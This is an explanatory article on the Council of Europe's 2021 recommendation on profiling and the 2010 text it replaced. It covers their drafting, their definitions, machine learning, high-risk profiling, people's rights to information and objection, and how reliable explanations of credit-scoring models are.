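# The Council of Europe's 2021 recommendation on profiling, CM/Rec(2021)8

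## What the recommendation is, and the 2010 text it replaced

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2021)8 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2021) sets out principles on profiling, which means using computers to work out from personal data what someone is like or is likely to do. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 3 November 2021 and addressed it to the governments of member states. It does not bind them, but the ministers ask them to "take into account" the principles in its appendix, to translate and circulate the text, and to promote it among everyone involved in profiling, including companies. A bank that ignores the recommendation breaks no law unless a national law or a treaty happens to require the same thing. The recommendation replaced an earlier one on profiling, CM/Rec(2010)13, which is the source of many of its basic ideas.

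The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is a separate organisation from the European Union. In 2010 it had 47 member states, including Russia, Turkey and Switzerland, which have never belonged to the EU. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights issues judgments under that treaty that bind states. The Committee of Ministers, on which every member government has a seat, is the organisation's decision-making body. The ministers' deputies usually do the work, as they did for both profiling texts.

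Both recommendations build on Convention 108, a binding treaty on data protection that the Council of Europe opened for signature on 28 January 1981. States that ratify it accept rules on the quality of data and on sensitive data such as health records, and they must let people see and correct the data others hold about them. The rules cover public bodies and private companies, and countries outside Europe may join. By November 2010, 44 member states had ratified it. A modernised version, Convention 108+, opened for signature in 2018. Because the convention is general, the Committee of Ministers has used recommendations to explain what it means in particular fields, such as direct marketing (1985), police files (1987) and insurance (2002). Officially, these recommendations are standards of reference and "a request to consider the possibility" of passing laws that follow the principles.

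### How profiling works

That description comes from the explanatory memorandum to the 2010 text, a long commentary that takes up most of the Council of Europe's *The protection of individuals with regard to automatic processing of personal data* (2010) and is the best source for what the organisation meant by profiling. The drafters divided the process into three stages. First, someone collects and stores observations about many people, such as shopping baskets, phone bills or lists of journeys on public transport. Software then searches the stored data for correlations, without needing a theory to explain them. As an example of things with no obvious connection, the drafters give chocolate, a particular housing estate and the ability to repay a loan. Finally, someone applies a correlation to a particular person to infer something that the person never disclosed and that may not be true.

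The first two stages can run entirely on anonymous data, which Convention 108 does not cover, but the drafters still wanted all three stages treated as one process. Their example is an insurer that sets car premiums by the number of thefts in a neighbourhood. The theft figures are anonymous, but if they are out of date, an identifiable customer pays the wrong premium.

The recommendation does not treat everything a banker would call a profile as profiling. A bank that picks out the customers who earn more than 10,000 euros a month and own at least a million is not profiling them, because it only needs a simple database query to look up facts it already holds. Credit scoring does count as profiling, because the bank cannot look up who will repay. It has to study the histories of past borrowers, find the traits associated with default, and use them to estimate how likely a new applicant is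 to default.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, and 1,000 of them would default. The score rejects 1,200 applicants, of whom 700 would have defaulted.

| Invented example | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 500 | 700 | 1,200 |
| Accepted | 8,500 | 300 | 8,800 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

This is a good result for the bank. If it had lent to everybody, 10% of its loans would have gone bad, and now 300 in 8,800 do, or about 3.4%. But it also refused 500 people who would have repaid, more than 40% of all those it refused. A stricter threshold would catch some of the 300 but turn away more good payers, and a looser one would do the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the bank needs a better score. It finds out about the 300 when they stop paying, but the 500 never get the chance to show that they would have paid.

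The Council of Europe named four risks of profiling, which the 500 illustrate. One is invisibility. A customer who has never borrowed can't guess why the bank refused a loan, as someone who once fell behind on payments could, because the questions on the form looked harmless and the correlation behind them came from other people's records. Using those records this way is a problem in itself, because we normally hold people answerable for what they have done, and the 500 are answering for the defaults of strangers with whom they share a few characteristics.

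Profiling also produces errors, which careful work can reduce but not eliminate. The drafters compared it to terrorist blacklists based on statistical inference, which inevitably keep some harmless passengers off planes and may not stop dangerous ones. They concluded that access to essentials such as housing or a job should not depend solely on profiling, but left each state to take its own position.

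The last risk is that data move out of the context in which people gave them. A banker judging whether a client can repay should not look into the client's social life. But people use the same name, date of birth and address everywhere, and often the same computer to contact their doctor, trade union, bank and lover, so linking the data is technically easy. The combined data can reveal more intimate information than people originally gave. The drafters describe how an analyst could find a correlation between anonymous people's purchases and their sexual orientation, then use it to guess a named customer's orientation from a shopping basket.

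### The making of the 2010 text

The three stages come from a report that five experts wrote for the Consultative Committee, in which the parties to Convention 108 meet. Dinant, Lazaro and colleagues (2008), in *Application of Convention 108 to the profiling mechanism*, warned that people profiled without knowing it could end up in a "Kafkaesque situation", unable to control their computer image or even to understand where it came from. They also pointed out that Convention 108 lacked a right found in a 1995 EU directive, the right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. The experts discussed an additional protocol to the convention, which would have bound the states that ratified it. They wanted it to go further than the directive by entitling people to know about profiling, and at least in some cases to challenge it, even when it led to no important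 decision. In their conclusion, however, they proposed a recommendation.

In March 2009 the Committee of Ministers gave the drafting to its European Committee on Legal Co-operation, which was to work closely with the Consultative Committee. A public consultation followed later that year, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 23 November 2010. The United Kingdom reserved its government's right to comply with it or not, which the rules of procedure allow even though the text is not binding. The Council of Europe (2010) presented the recommendation in its press release as the first text to set internationally agreed minimum privacy standards for profiling.

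The 2010 recommendation defined a "profile" as a set of data characterising a category of people, and "profiling" as applying such a profile to an individual, particularly to take decisions about that person or to analyse or predict their preferences, behaviour and attitudes.

Most of the rules in the 2010 recommendation applied the general principles of Convention 108 to profiling. Anyone who profiled people needed a legal ground, such as the person's consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that the person's own rights did not outweigh. Controllers, meaning those who decide why and how to process the data, were to tell people that they would be profiled and for what purpose, and to recheck their statistical inferences from time to time. By default, online services were to offer information about themselves without profiling visitors. Sensitive data could not be used unless national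 law provided safeguards and the purpose required the data. The recommendation also called on states to forbid, in principle, the profiling of children and others unable to consent for themselves.

People who were profiled gained the right to ask for the logic behind the profile, at least where it led to an automated decision. They could also object to the use of their data, but they needed "compelling legitimate grounds" unless the data was used for direct marketing, where no reason was required. The memorandum gives an example of such grounds. A bank turns down an applicant because of where they live, their lack of a telephone contract and their unstable work. The applicant could answer that one employer after another had gone bankrupt, and that a new job had forced them to move in a hurry.

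A separate principle let people object to an important decision based solely on profiling, with two exceptions. One exception covered steps taken at the person's request before a contract, such as considering a loan application. So a bank could refuse the 500 by score alone and stay within this principle, provided it had some safeguard, such as letting applicants give their side.

The 2010 text's requirement that data be relevant to the purpose conflicts with how profiling works. The drafters took it to exclude data with no apparent link to the expected result. On this reading, a company selling a major consumer product should not ask whether people keep a goldfish or read *Asterix*, even if the answers turn out to predict sales. But the purpose of searching for correlations is to find links that nobody expected. Dinant and colleagues had already quoted Ann Cavoukian, of the Ontario privacy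 commissioner's office, who wrote in 1998 that a data miner cannot know at the outset which data will prove valuable. The 2010 text did not resolve this conflict, and machine learning later made it worse.

### Criticism, and the exemption for states

European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil liberties groups, criticized the June 2010 draft in its *ENDitorial* (2010) for describing grave risks to rights and dignity but doing little to reduce them. Much of the wording came from Convention 108, and it left open what informed consent would mean in practice, or how people could correct data that identified them only indirectly. EDRi was more critical of how the draft treated the state. Earlier drafts had dealt with the private sector and let each country decide whether to include its public bodies. The June draft covered both, but in EDRi's reading it took state profiling for granted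 and let governments exempt themselves from the sections on lawfulness, information and individual rights whenever they found this "necessary".

The memorandum gives the Council of Europe's reasons for covering the public sector. Governments increasingly hand their tasks to companies, which makes the public and private sectors hard to separate. One example is a private firm that transports prisoners and profiles them. Rules that covered only companies would distort competition between those who profile. They would also leave people unprotected where mistakes can harm them most, because public authorities use profiling to award benefits, can draw on data from every department, and can target large parts of the population. Convention 108 does not distinguish between the two sectors.

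These are good reasons for including the state, but they do not answer EDRi's objection to the exemption, which remained in the adopted text. Governments could set aside the three central sections for state security, public safety, the fight against crime or the "monetary interests of the state". According to the memorandum, the last of these covers measures against tax and benefit fraud, which are among the most common reasons for a state to profile its citizens. The exemption was still broad, even though national law had to provide for it and it had to be necessary in a democratic society, a test on which the European Court of Human Rights has a large body of case law.

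The text became weaker on two points after EDRi wrote. The Council of Europe's *Draft Recommendation on the Protection of Individuals with Regard to Automatic Processing* (2010), dated 31 August, included a general principle that profiling "requires transparency" and must not lead to discrimination contrary to law. It also gave people a right to learn, on request, the significance and likely consequences of their profile. The version that ministers adopted in November omits both provisions, although it still guarantees respect for non-discrimination in general terms and lists the expected effects of a profile among the things a controller might disclose when collecting data. According to Hunton's *Council of Europe Issues Recommendation on the Protection of Individuals*, a law firm's summary, the International Chamber of Commerce was also unhappy, because it thought that the text took too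 little account of the constraints on companies and left key principles unclear.

### The 2010 definition and the GDPR

The 2010 recommendation's most traceable effect was on the law of a different organisation, the EU. In 2012 the European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is binding law throughout the EU. The proposal had an article on measures based on profiling but did not define the term. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body made up mainly of the EU's national data protection authorities, wanted a definition. Its *Advice paper on essential elements of a definition and a provision on profiling* (2013) offered one expressly based on the 2010 recommendation and the Commission's draft article. The paper also cited the recommendation as the model for telling people that profiling will take place, for what purpose and by what logic.

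The GDPR as adopted in 2016 defines profiling as any automated processing of personal data to "evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, in particular to analyse or predict matters such as their work performance, health, economic situation or behaviour. Sources disagree somewhat about how much of this definition comes from the 2010 recommendation. In a later report for the Council of Europe, Yves Poullet and Benoît Frénay wrote that the GDPR definition "does not deviate" from the 2010 one, and they credited the recommendation with the GDPR's paying attention to profiling at all. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) described the GDPR's definition as inspired by the recommendation's but not identical to it, because the recommendation leaves out processing that involves no inference.

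The wording supports the authorities' view. The GDPR's definition doesn't mention a category or a profile to apply, so a firm that evaluates someone purely on that person's own record can fall under it but outside the 2010 text. The phrase about evaluating "certain personal aspects" predates both texts and appears in the EU directive of 1995. So does a right to know the logic of automated processing, which Poullet and Frénay count among the recommendation's legacies, though Poullet was one of the five experts of 2008 and so not a disinterested judge. The words "analyse or predict" are more likely to have come from the 2010 text, since they have a counterpart in its definition but none in the directive's article on automated decisions. In 2021 the Council of Europe in turn adopted most of the GDPR's wording for its own new definition.

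## Why machine learning led to a rewrite, and what the new text asks of those who profile

By June 2019 the Council of Europe's work list included re-examining the 2010 recommendation, along with facial recognition and data protection in schools. The Consultative Committee took advice from two academics at the University of Namur in Belgium: Yves Poullet, a lawyer and one of the five experts of 2008, and Benoît Frénay, a computer scientist. The first English version of their report, Frenay and Poullet's *Profiling and Convention 108+* (2019), is dated 18 November 2019, and the final version, the Council of Europe's *Profiling and Convention 108+* (2020), is dated 26 October 2020.

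They thought the 2010 text had been ahead of its time, but that the software had since changed. Earlier profilers used expert systems, in which programmers wrote down the rules that human specialists used, so anyone could read those rules. In machine learning, the computer derives the rules from examples.

The report explains this with an estate agency that wants to predict what a property will sell for. The agency has records of past sales and starts with a formula:

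price = a × surface area + b × bedrooms + c × nearby shops + d × noise pollution + e × age

Training means searching for the values of a to e that bring the formula's results as close as possible to the prices the agency got. The formula with those values filled in is the model, and prediction means applying it to a new property. Suppose, with invented numbers and only three of the five terms, that training gives 2,000 euros per square metre, 5,000 per bedroom and minus 1,000 per year of age. The model then predicts a price of 195,000 euros for a 20-year-old flat of 100 square metres with three bedrooms. If the agency trains a model on data about its customers instead of its flats, to predict which of them will go to a competitor, it is profiling.

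### What had changed since 2010

Nobody in this process has to describe the typical customer who leaves, so it fit poorly with the 2010 definition, which depended on the profile of a category. Poullet (2020), in *Why do we need new recommandations on profiling*, told a Council of Europe webinar that July that many models make predictions or decisions directly from the data, without creating a profile first. A shop's software can choose an advertisement for one person without assigning that person to a group. The old definition could arguably be stretched to cover this, since everyone with the same score forms a category of sorts. But the two experts acknowledged that a written profile is useful because it shows the criteria, so people can see when a whole category is getting worse treatment.

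A machine-learning model can have too many calculations for a person to interpret, even if its engineers know every one. Inception-v3, a Google neural network for recognising images, has 23,885,392 parameters, whereas one estate agency's formula has five. According to the report for the Council of Europe, more transparent models are mostly less accurate on complex problems, and the choice of model should depend largely on the risk to the people profiled. Few people need to know why software recommended a song, but someone who is refused a loan needs a reason. The choice is harder in medicine, where a doctor may have to decide between a model that is usually right and one that can be explained.

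The work now also involves more people and organisations. In 2017 researchers at Stanford took Inception-v3, which others had already trained on a public collection of everyday photographs, and retrained it on 129,450 pictures of skin lesions. Such retraining is common because few organisations have enough pictures or money to train a model from scratch. Either set of pictures can introduce a bias, and the people who made the first set cannot control how others use it. Poullet and Frénay wanted each participant to answer for its own part, but warned against placing heavy duties on those who give their software away, because everyone else builds on it.

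Poullet was mainly concerned about the effect of profiling on groups. In Poullet's example, an AI system concludes that single chess players over 50 with a red car are 90% likely to be criminals. This harms chess players all over the world, including those whose data the system never processed. Data protection law gives individuals rights over data about themselves, and it deals with discrimination mainly through its list of sensitive data, which does not include playing chess. The example slightly overstates the gap, because a chess player has the same rights as anyone else once the police run the model on them by name. But those rights don't help the others who fit the description. Profiling raises a similar problem in insurance, which exists to share risk among customers. The closer each premium comes to the customer's own predicted risk, the less risk they share.

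### From the experts' draft to the adopted text

The experts also rewrote the recommendation itself. Their French draft, the Council of Europe's *Profilage et la Convention 108+* (2019), dates from 7 November 2019. They presented their proposals at a plenary meeting later that month, and the committee invited written comments by 6 December, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2019). They showed newer wording at the July 2020 webinar. At the next plenary on the subject, in November 2020, the committee again invited comments, by 11 December. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020), the committee's bureau would then finish the draft, members would approve it in writing, and the steering committee on media and the information society would pass it to the Committee of Ministers. The ministers' deputies adopted the recommendation almost a year later.

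| Subject | Experts' draft, November 2019 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being and society | Profiling must contribute to both | It should contribute, or at least do no harm |
| Manipulation | Profiling must not aim to manipulate vulnerable people | It should not aim to manipulate anyone profiled, or those close to them |
| High-risk profiling | Four cases | Four examples |
| Online platforms | High-risk if they have a large share of the market | High-risk if they profile a very large number of people |
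| Accuracy | No threshold | "Specific thresholds", without figures |
| Training of models | No duty to document it | Controllers should document it |
| National authority on AI risks | States should create one | States may have one |

The change on well-being came late. The webinar slides, Poullet and Frenay's *Towards CoE NEW recommendations on profiling*, still included the requirement that profiling "must contribute" to the well-being of individuals and to an inclusive, democratic and sustainable society. Principle 2.2 of the adopted text accepts profiling that does neither, as long as it does no damage. This is a weaker requirement, and a bank whose score helps only the bank could now meet it, though it would have failed the experts' version. But the stronger wording would have been hard to apply. A shop that uses profiling to recommend lawnmowers may well please its customers, but it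 would struggle to show that it contributes to a democratic society.

The redrafting weakened some parts of the text but strengthened others. Several of the most demanding passages on machine learning, including those on accuracy, documented training and non-personal data, were added after the 2019 draft. The redrafting also extended the protection against manipulation to everyone. The committee did not attribute any of these changes to a particular government or organisation in its meeting reports. It published delegations' comments in a separate compilation in November 2020.

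### The new definitions

The Council of Europe's 2021 definition of profiling follows the GDPR's but explicitly mentions machine learning. Because the definition does not depend on a profile, it covers a lender whose model turns an application directly into a number. The ministers still kept a definition of "profile", but widened it to include data attributed to a single individual as well as data that characterise a category.

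The recommendation defines a "model" as a mathematical abstraction that gives a simplified description of data to solve a task, which is almost word for word the definition in the experts' report. The estate agency's formula is an example. Machine learning processing uses statistical methods to let computers improve at a task without being explicitly programmed for it. The special provisions on machine learning therefore don't apply to a bank whose staff write the lending rules by hand, but the rest of the recommendation does.

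The definition of artificial intelligence is less helpful. In 2019 the experts had proposed defining it as a set of sciences and techniques for reproducing human cognitive abilities by machine. The adopted text refers instead to a system that "displays intelligent behaviour" by, among other things, analysing its environment and acting with some autonomy towards specific goals. The new definition at least describes a product that a company can buy or switch off, but it leaves "intelligent" undefined. This vagueness matters less because processing can count as profiling whether or not anyone calls the software intelligent.

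### High-risk profiling

Some of the stricter principles apply only to high-risk profiling, or apply to it in every case. For example, a small firm that does high-risk profiling gets no relief because of its size, and if it relies on people's consent, that consent should be explicit. The recommendation gives four examples of what "high-risk profiling" may cover.

- Profiling with legal effects or a significant impact on a person, or on the group that the profiling identifies. A bank's refusal of a loan is an obvious case, and so is software that marks out a district as likely to harbour criminals.
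- Profiling that risks influencing people unduly because of who they are, the context or the purpose, especially where the profiler knows much more than they do. An advertiser might work out when teenagers feel insecure and send them offers at that moment.
- Profiling that uses special categories of data or tries to detect them. Poullet and Frénay mention picking out surnames ending in "ski" to find people of Polish origin. The surnames are not sensitive, but the purpose is.
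- Profiling that affects a very large number of people, including profiling by online platforms for themselves or for others. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used data from Facebook to predict and influence votes, in an affair that affected 87 million users.

The fourth example fits poorly with the experts' reasoning. They had used music recommendations to illustrate profiling that can safely go unexplained, yet a music platform with enough listeners now comes under the same heading as a lender. Size is a reasonable sign of collective risk, since a small bias in what a huge platform recommends can affect a whole culture, but it is a poor guide to the risk to any one listener. The report for the Council of Europe had also singled out recruitment and prices that vary with the customer's profile, but the ministers named neither. Recruitment easily meets the test of significant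 impact, while someone charged three euros more for a train ticket might have to argue that the impact was significant.

### Choosing the data

Under Principle 2.3, organisations should ensure the relevance and quality of all data that could inform a prediction about someone, including non-personal data. This is because people can suffer from errors in data that are not about them, as in the 2010 example of the insurer with outdated theft figures. Police software, for example, may combine a suspect's file with crime statistics for each part of a city.

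But the drafters conceded, both there and in principle 3.2, that nobody yet knows in advance which data will help to predict. The experts' report gives the imaginary example of tax officials whose software searches huge databases for signs of fraud. The software links fraud to managers of companies with 200 to 400 employees who own a red car, take package holidays to the Mediterranean and have a child and a dog. No official would have thought to ask about a dog, so they could find the link only by collecting everything first, which a rule about relevance should prevent.

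In response, the ministers wrote in principle 3.2 that it is "important to limit" profiling to categories of data that people can reasonably expect a profiler to take into account, given the purpose of the profiling. The Council of Europe's 2019 draft included an example, later dropped, of a housing authority that ranks applicants partly by how many sentimental films they watch online. Even if the films predicted something useful, no applicant would expect them to count, so the authority should leave them out.

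This rule is better than the 2010 one because a housing authority can apply it before collecting any data. The authority could first exclude the categories of data that nobody would expect it to use, then train the model, and then drop any data that proved useless, since controllers should also eliminate unnecessary data under principle 7.8. The model would lose some accuracy, because a few of the excluded data would have helped.

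The rule still has weak points. Expectations follow practice, so if every lender starts to look at applicants' phones, applicants will come to expect it. The limit also applies to categories of data, which can be very broad. Most borrowers expect a bank to look at their account, but perhaps not at how much chocolate they buy. Some profiling also begins without a clear purpose. A hospital may use software to sort its patients into groups just to see what groups there are, so patients have little basis for any expectation.

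### Checking the model

Controllers, and processors where they are involved, should correct whatever makes their data inaccurate and limit errors and bias. They should also periodically recheck the data, the statistical inferences and the effect on people's rights. Under principle 3.12, if they acquire data or an algorithm from someone else, they should obtain the documents they need to check its quality and fitness for their purpose. So a bank can't simply blame the company that sold it a credit score. The Council of Europe's experts had also wanted commercial suppliers to document what their products should and should not be used for. Principle 3.12 puts the duty on the buyer alone, which is little help to a small bank if a large supplier refuses to provide the documents.

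A separate group of principles covers systems that learn. Under principle 7.7, these systems should be reliable throughout their life, with procedures for breakdowns and errors. Their results should be reproducible, so that the same application gets the same result each time. They should also withstand attacks and manipulation, such as the insertion of false records into the training data.

Under Principle 7.8, the data should also be representative. Poullet and Frénay describe databases for recognising wedding pictures that consist overwhelmingly of western-style weddings, and commercial face recognition trained mostly on white men. Controllers should remove data that could bias the results, but this can be difficult. As the experts point out, a lender that never records skin colour can still reproduce its effects through addresses and wages, and wages are also what a lender most needs to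 know.

The same principle requires that results meet "specific thresholds of accuracy", but it doesn't set a figure or specify who should choose one or what to measure. The invented bank from the previous section shows why these choices matter. Its score was right for 9,200 of 10,000 applicants, the 8,500 it accepted who would repay and the 700 it refused who would default. That is 92%, but a bank that lent to everybody would have been right for 90%. Among the people the bank refused, the score was right only 58% of the time. The bank could therefore keep using the score if the threshold were 90% accuracy overall, but not if it were 90% accuracy among refusals.

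The bank could not even work out the figure for refusals without lending to some of the people its score rejects.

The principle lets a controller pick whichever threshold its model already meets. There are good reasons not to set a single threshold for uses as different as recommending songs and detecting tumours, but the ministers could have asked each controller to choose a measure, justify it and publish the result.

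### People who can intervene

Principle 2.4 notes that humans design every automated decision system and remain responsible for what goes into it and what happens with the results. Such systems "must allow operational human intervention" where this is appropriate or necessary for them to work legitimately, which includes being fair and not discriminating. Principle 2.6 adds that automated decision-making should preserve the autonomy of that intervention, and it forbids profiling that results in discrimination against individuals, groups or communities. The word "must" is unusually firm for this text, but neither principle is binding.

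It is difficult to ensure that human intervention is autonomous. The experts observed in their report for the Council of Europe that a computer's suggestion carries a strong presumption of truth, so an employee who departs from it risks looking mistaken or biased. They wanted to know whether employees have the time and competence to disagree, and whether they ever do. An employee with two minutes for each file and a manager who counts exceptions is hardly autonomous. The adopted text contains no comparable test and does not specify when intervention is "appropriate".

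### Impact assessment and certification

Under principle 7.9, controllers should document how they trained a model and regularly assess its impact to keep track of individual and collective risks, and should do so in any event when the profiling is high-risk. One assessment at the start would not be enough, because uses change. The experts give the example of a system built for personalised advertising that ends up excluding customers once it has more data and new algorithms.

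The assessment team should include people who understand the legal, social, ethical and technical effects, and should consult representatives of those with an interest in the profiling. The 2019 draft did not include the profiled people themselves among those to be consulted, but the experts had added them by July 2020. Consultation is straightforward for an employer that wants to score its staff, since it can talk to a trade union. It is much harder with the groups that worried Poullet most, such as single chess players with red cars, who have no association and don't know they are a group before the profiling puts them in one.

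The recommendation is also unclear about how independent the team has to be. Principle 2.10 calls for "multidisciplinary, independent teams" to assess the risks of automated decisions based on AI. Under Principle 7.9, controllers are to surround themselves with a team of qualified professionals, which a company could read as permission to use its own staff.

The experts had also wanted an outside check. Their national authority would have audited, tested and labelled AI systems, with compulsory reviews for the public sector and mostly voluntary ones for companies. Under the Council of Europe's adopted text, states and supervisory authorities should instead encourage independent certification, particularly of the training and the resulting model. Certificates should be time-limited and public, and holding one does not reduce a company's liability. Because certification is voluntary, a careless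 lender can skip it, and it will mostly attract companies that expect to pass. A label may still help a careful lender stand out.

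## What people who are profiled can know, refuse and challenge

Suppose a machine-learning model scored one of the 500 people whom the invented bank refused although they would have repaid. This is high-risk profiling, so the stricter rules apply.

### Before the decision

Under principle 3.4 of the Council of Europe's adopted text, the bank needs one of six lawful grounds to profile the applicant. Three of these are that a national law explicitly provides for the profiling, that the applicant consents, or that the profiling is necessary for a contract or for steps the applicant requested before one. The others are a task in the public interest, someone's vital interests, and a legitimate interest of the bank that the applicant's rights do not override. A bank that relies on its legitimate interest should now explain why it needs the profiling, and it can't use this ground for special categories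 of data.

A lender rarely needs consent to profile loan applicants, because they have asked it to take steps towards a contract. Consent matters more for other uses of the application, such as choosing which insurance to advertise to the applicant. Consent should be explicit if the profiling is high-risk, and under principle 3.6 the lender should not make it a condition of the service. The lender also has to prove that the applicant knew what they were agreeing to.

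In their expert report for the Council of Europe, Poullet and Frénay thought consent would seldom be valid, because clicking "I agree" is not a genuine choice and each customer faces a much more powerful company alone. They would have preferred consumer groups to negotiate the terms of large-scale profiling on everyone's behalf. The ministers instead tried to improve each person's choice. Under principle 2.8, people should be able to opt in to profiling and choose between its purposes or degrees, at least where it requires their consent. Poullet's paper for the July 2020 webinar had referred to opting out, although Poullet and Frénay's slides for the same event already had "opt in". People who never change their settings avoid being profiled only if the system is opt-in.

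Principle 3.8 narrows a protection from the 2010 recommendation, which by default let visitors read about a service without being profiled. The default now covers only "online intermediary services", such as search engines, marketplaces and social networks. That includes a loan comparison site, but perhaps not a bank's own website. Under principle 3.7, people should still, as far as possible, be able to look up a bank's interest rates without giving personal data.

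The ban on manipulation in principle 2.7 depends on the purpose of the profiling. Suppose a bank advertises its most expensive loans to customers just before payday, when their accounts are nearly empty. If a manager chose that moment to exploit them, the bank has gone against the principle. But software designed to sell as many loans as possible could select the same moment without anyone intending to manipulate the customers. Because the recommendation does not define manipulation, the bank could then plausibly argue that it had not manipulated them.

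Under Principle 3.14, states should prohibit processing that aims to detect or predict ethnic origin, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, health or sexual life, unless the law contains safeguards and the data are strictly necessary for a lawful and specific purpose. The Council of Europe's 2019 draft recommended only safeguards, and did not mention ethnicity, health or sexual life in this principle. The Council of Europe's news item *Profiling should not harm human rights nor democratic societies* (2021) gives only the conditions and omits the word "prohibited", which makes the rule look milder than it is.

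This rule also depends on purpose. If a lender's model disadvantages an ethnic minority by using addresses and wages, only the general ban on discrimination applies, because the lender isn't trying to detect anyone's ethnicity. A lender that wants to check its model for this problem may have to guess applicants' ethnicity from their names, which it should do only if national law provides the safeguards.

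### What the applicant can find out

The bank should tell applicants, no later than when they hand over the form, that it will profile them, on what legal basis and for what purpose. Under Principle 4.1, it should also tell them the categories of data, who will receive the results, and how to object or complain. To make the profiling fair, the bank may also need to disclose its other sources, how long it keeps the data, the potential impact, and "meaningful information" about the reasoning or the model. The Council of Europe's 2010 list included neither the legal basis nor the reasoning. If the bank buys data from a credit bureau, it should disclose where the data came from, at least in a general notice.

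Few people read notices about profiling. The experts' 2019 draft said that controllers "should" display a standard icon that would show at a glance that profiling was going on and link to the details. Principle 4.3 of the recommendation says that they "could", so a bank can omit the icon without departing from the recommendation.

Under Principle 4.5, a controller need not tell people what they already know. A controller that obtained the data from another source also need not inform people if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, or if national law restricts the right to be informed. The 2021 text drops the 2010 text's call for safeguards in such cases. But the effort exemption no longer covers data that people supply themselves, so a bank can't use it to avoid informing someone who has just filled in its form.

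The applicant can learn more by asking. Under principle 5.1, the bank should give them their own data, including data it processed under a pseudonym, and whatever it inferred about them. A predicted 15% risk of default would count as a profile under the wider definition. The bank should also provide the name and address of the person who handles challenges. If it used machine learning, it should provide information about the model, and that information "must enable the data subject to understand the reasons for the decision".

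The principle still uses the word "reasoning" for what lies behind the processing. Poullet and Frénay criticized the word because a machine-learning model finds correlations and doesn't reason. They asked whether people would have to take a course in machine learning to understand the answer. They wanted the bank to disclose everything that went into the result and roughly how much weight each type of data carried, but the adopted text does not mention weights.

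### After the refusal

The applicant can object to the bank's use of their data at any time. Under principle 5.3 they need only give grounds that concern them, not the "compelling" grounds that the 2010 recommendation required. The bank then has to stop unless it can show legitimate grounds that override their interests. This is an improvement, because the bank knows better than the applicant why it needs the data. It may not help much with a loan, though, since a bank that can't assess someone's risk will probably not lend to them.

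Principle 5.5 keeps the separate right to object to decisions based solely on profiling. It also keeps two exceptions, one for decisions that the law provides for and one for contracts and the steps before them, and both require safeguards. The second exception is slightly narrower than before, because the decision must now have been "needed" for the contract or those steps. An applicant whom a bank refused automatically could argue that the bank didn't need to decide that way, since an employee could have read the file. Poullet and Frénay had warned against sweeping exceptions for contracts, but their own draft kept this one.

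Many banks would avoid principle 5.5 by having an employee confirm each score. Principle 5.6 therefore covers every decision or draft decision a profiling system produces, including a recommendation shown to a loan officer. The ministers "strongly recommended" that the controller consider the particular circumstances of the data and let a designated person depart from the result when there are reasonable arguments for doing so. In high-risk cases, the controller should also explain the algorithm and its consequences to the person profiled.

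Where there are signs of discrimination, the controller should provide evidence that it did not occur. If the controller is a bank, this shifts much of the work of proof from the applicant to the bank, which has the data. But the applicant first needs some sign of discrimination, and one refusal letter doesn't provide it because it doesn't show how the bank treated other people.

Under principle 5.7, everyone affected by a decision based on profiling should have the right to a meaningful explanation, whether or not an employee was involved in the decision. The preamble to the 2010 recommendation said that the right to know the logic behind profiling should not adversely affect trade secrets. Under the 2021 text, an organisation may invoke trade secrets only where disclosure would seriously affect its rights, and the person must still be able to understand the decision. For example, a bank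 that scores applicants could probably keep its code and exact formula secret, but it could not just tell an applicant that its scoring system is confidential.

Under principle 5.8, the applicant can then challenge the profiling before a person nominated by the bank, who has full information about the profiling and is qualified to change or delete the decision. In July 2020, Poullet had proposed "a competent authority" for this role.

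A bank can appoint an insider who knows the system and can correct an obvious mistake the same day, while a public authority might take months over a small loan. The applicant can still go to the supervisory authority or a court. But the bank pays the insider, and the principle does not require independence, a deadline or written reasons. An insider who overturned many refusals would also be criticizing a system the bank had paid for. Poullet's version would have given the applicant an outsider with the same access to information, which a court may not have without an expert.

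### How reliable the explanations are

These rights depend on the bank being able to explain its model, which is easy if the model is a simple formula. Suppose it gives applicants 3 points for every year at their current address, and the average applicant has been at theirs for seven years. The bank can tell someone who moved in a year ago that they got 3 × (7 − 1) = 18 points fewer than average for time at their address.

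In a more complex model, a recent move might count against someone only if they have also changed jobs. The move is then not worth a fixed number of points, so the bank needs a method for working out how much each fact contributed to the result. The best-known methods are SHAP, which averages the effect of each fact over different combinations of the others, and LIME, which varies the application slightly and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs.

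LIME and SHAP can disagree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a test on credit-risk data, they agreed on eight of the ten most important factors, but home ownership, which LIME ranked first, came eleventh under SHAP. These were overall rankings, not the reasons for a single refusal, but a bank that can choose its method has some choice over the reasons it gives. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a study of credit card defaults in Taiwan, found that the strongest and weakest factors kept similar SHAP rankings from one model to another, and that the unstable rankings were in between. A bank's explanation is therefore more reliable when it cites one of its model's strongest factors.

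The reasons given for a decision also depend on the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared models that made identical predictions on 24 datasets. In 35% of the comparisons, the ranking of reasons differed substantially, mostly when the models were of different types. In one example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age. This is only a limited problem for principle 5.7, because only one model refused our applicant and they are entitled to that model's reasons. But those reasons may not be the real reasons the applicant might default.

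*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection. Its test starts with all the models the bank might be using that would refuse this applicant, then discards those that would have produced a different explanation. If the remaining set of models is as complex as before, the explanation has provided no substantial information. The paper proves that SHAP fails this test for decision trees in general, though it passes for trees with few levels. Explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if" fail it for a very broad class of models. An applicant who learns that another 200 euros a month would have been enough can't conclude that 300 would be, because a sufficiently erratic model might refuse them again.

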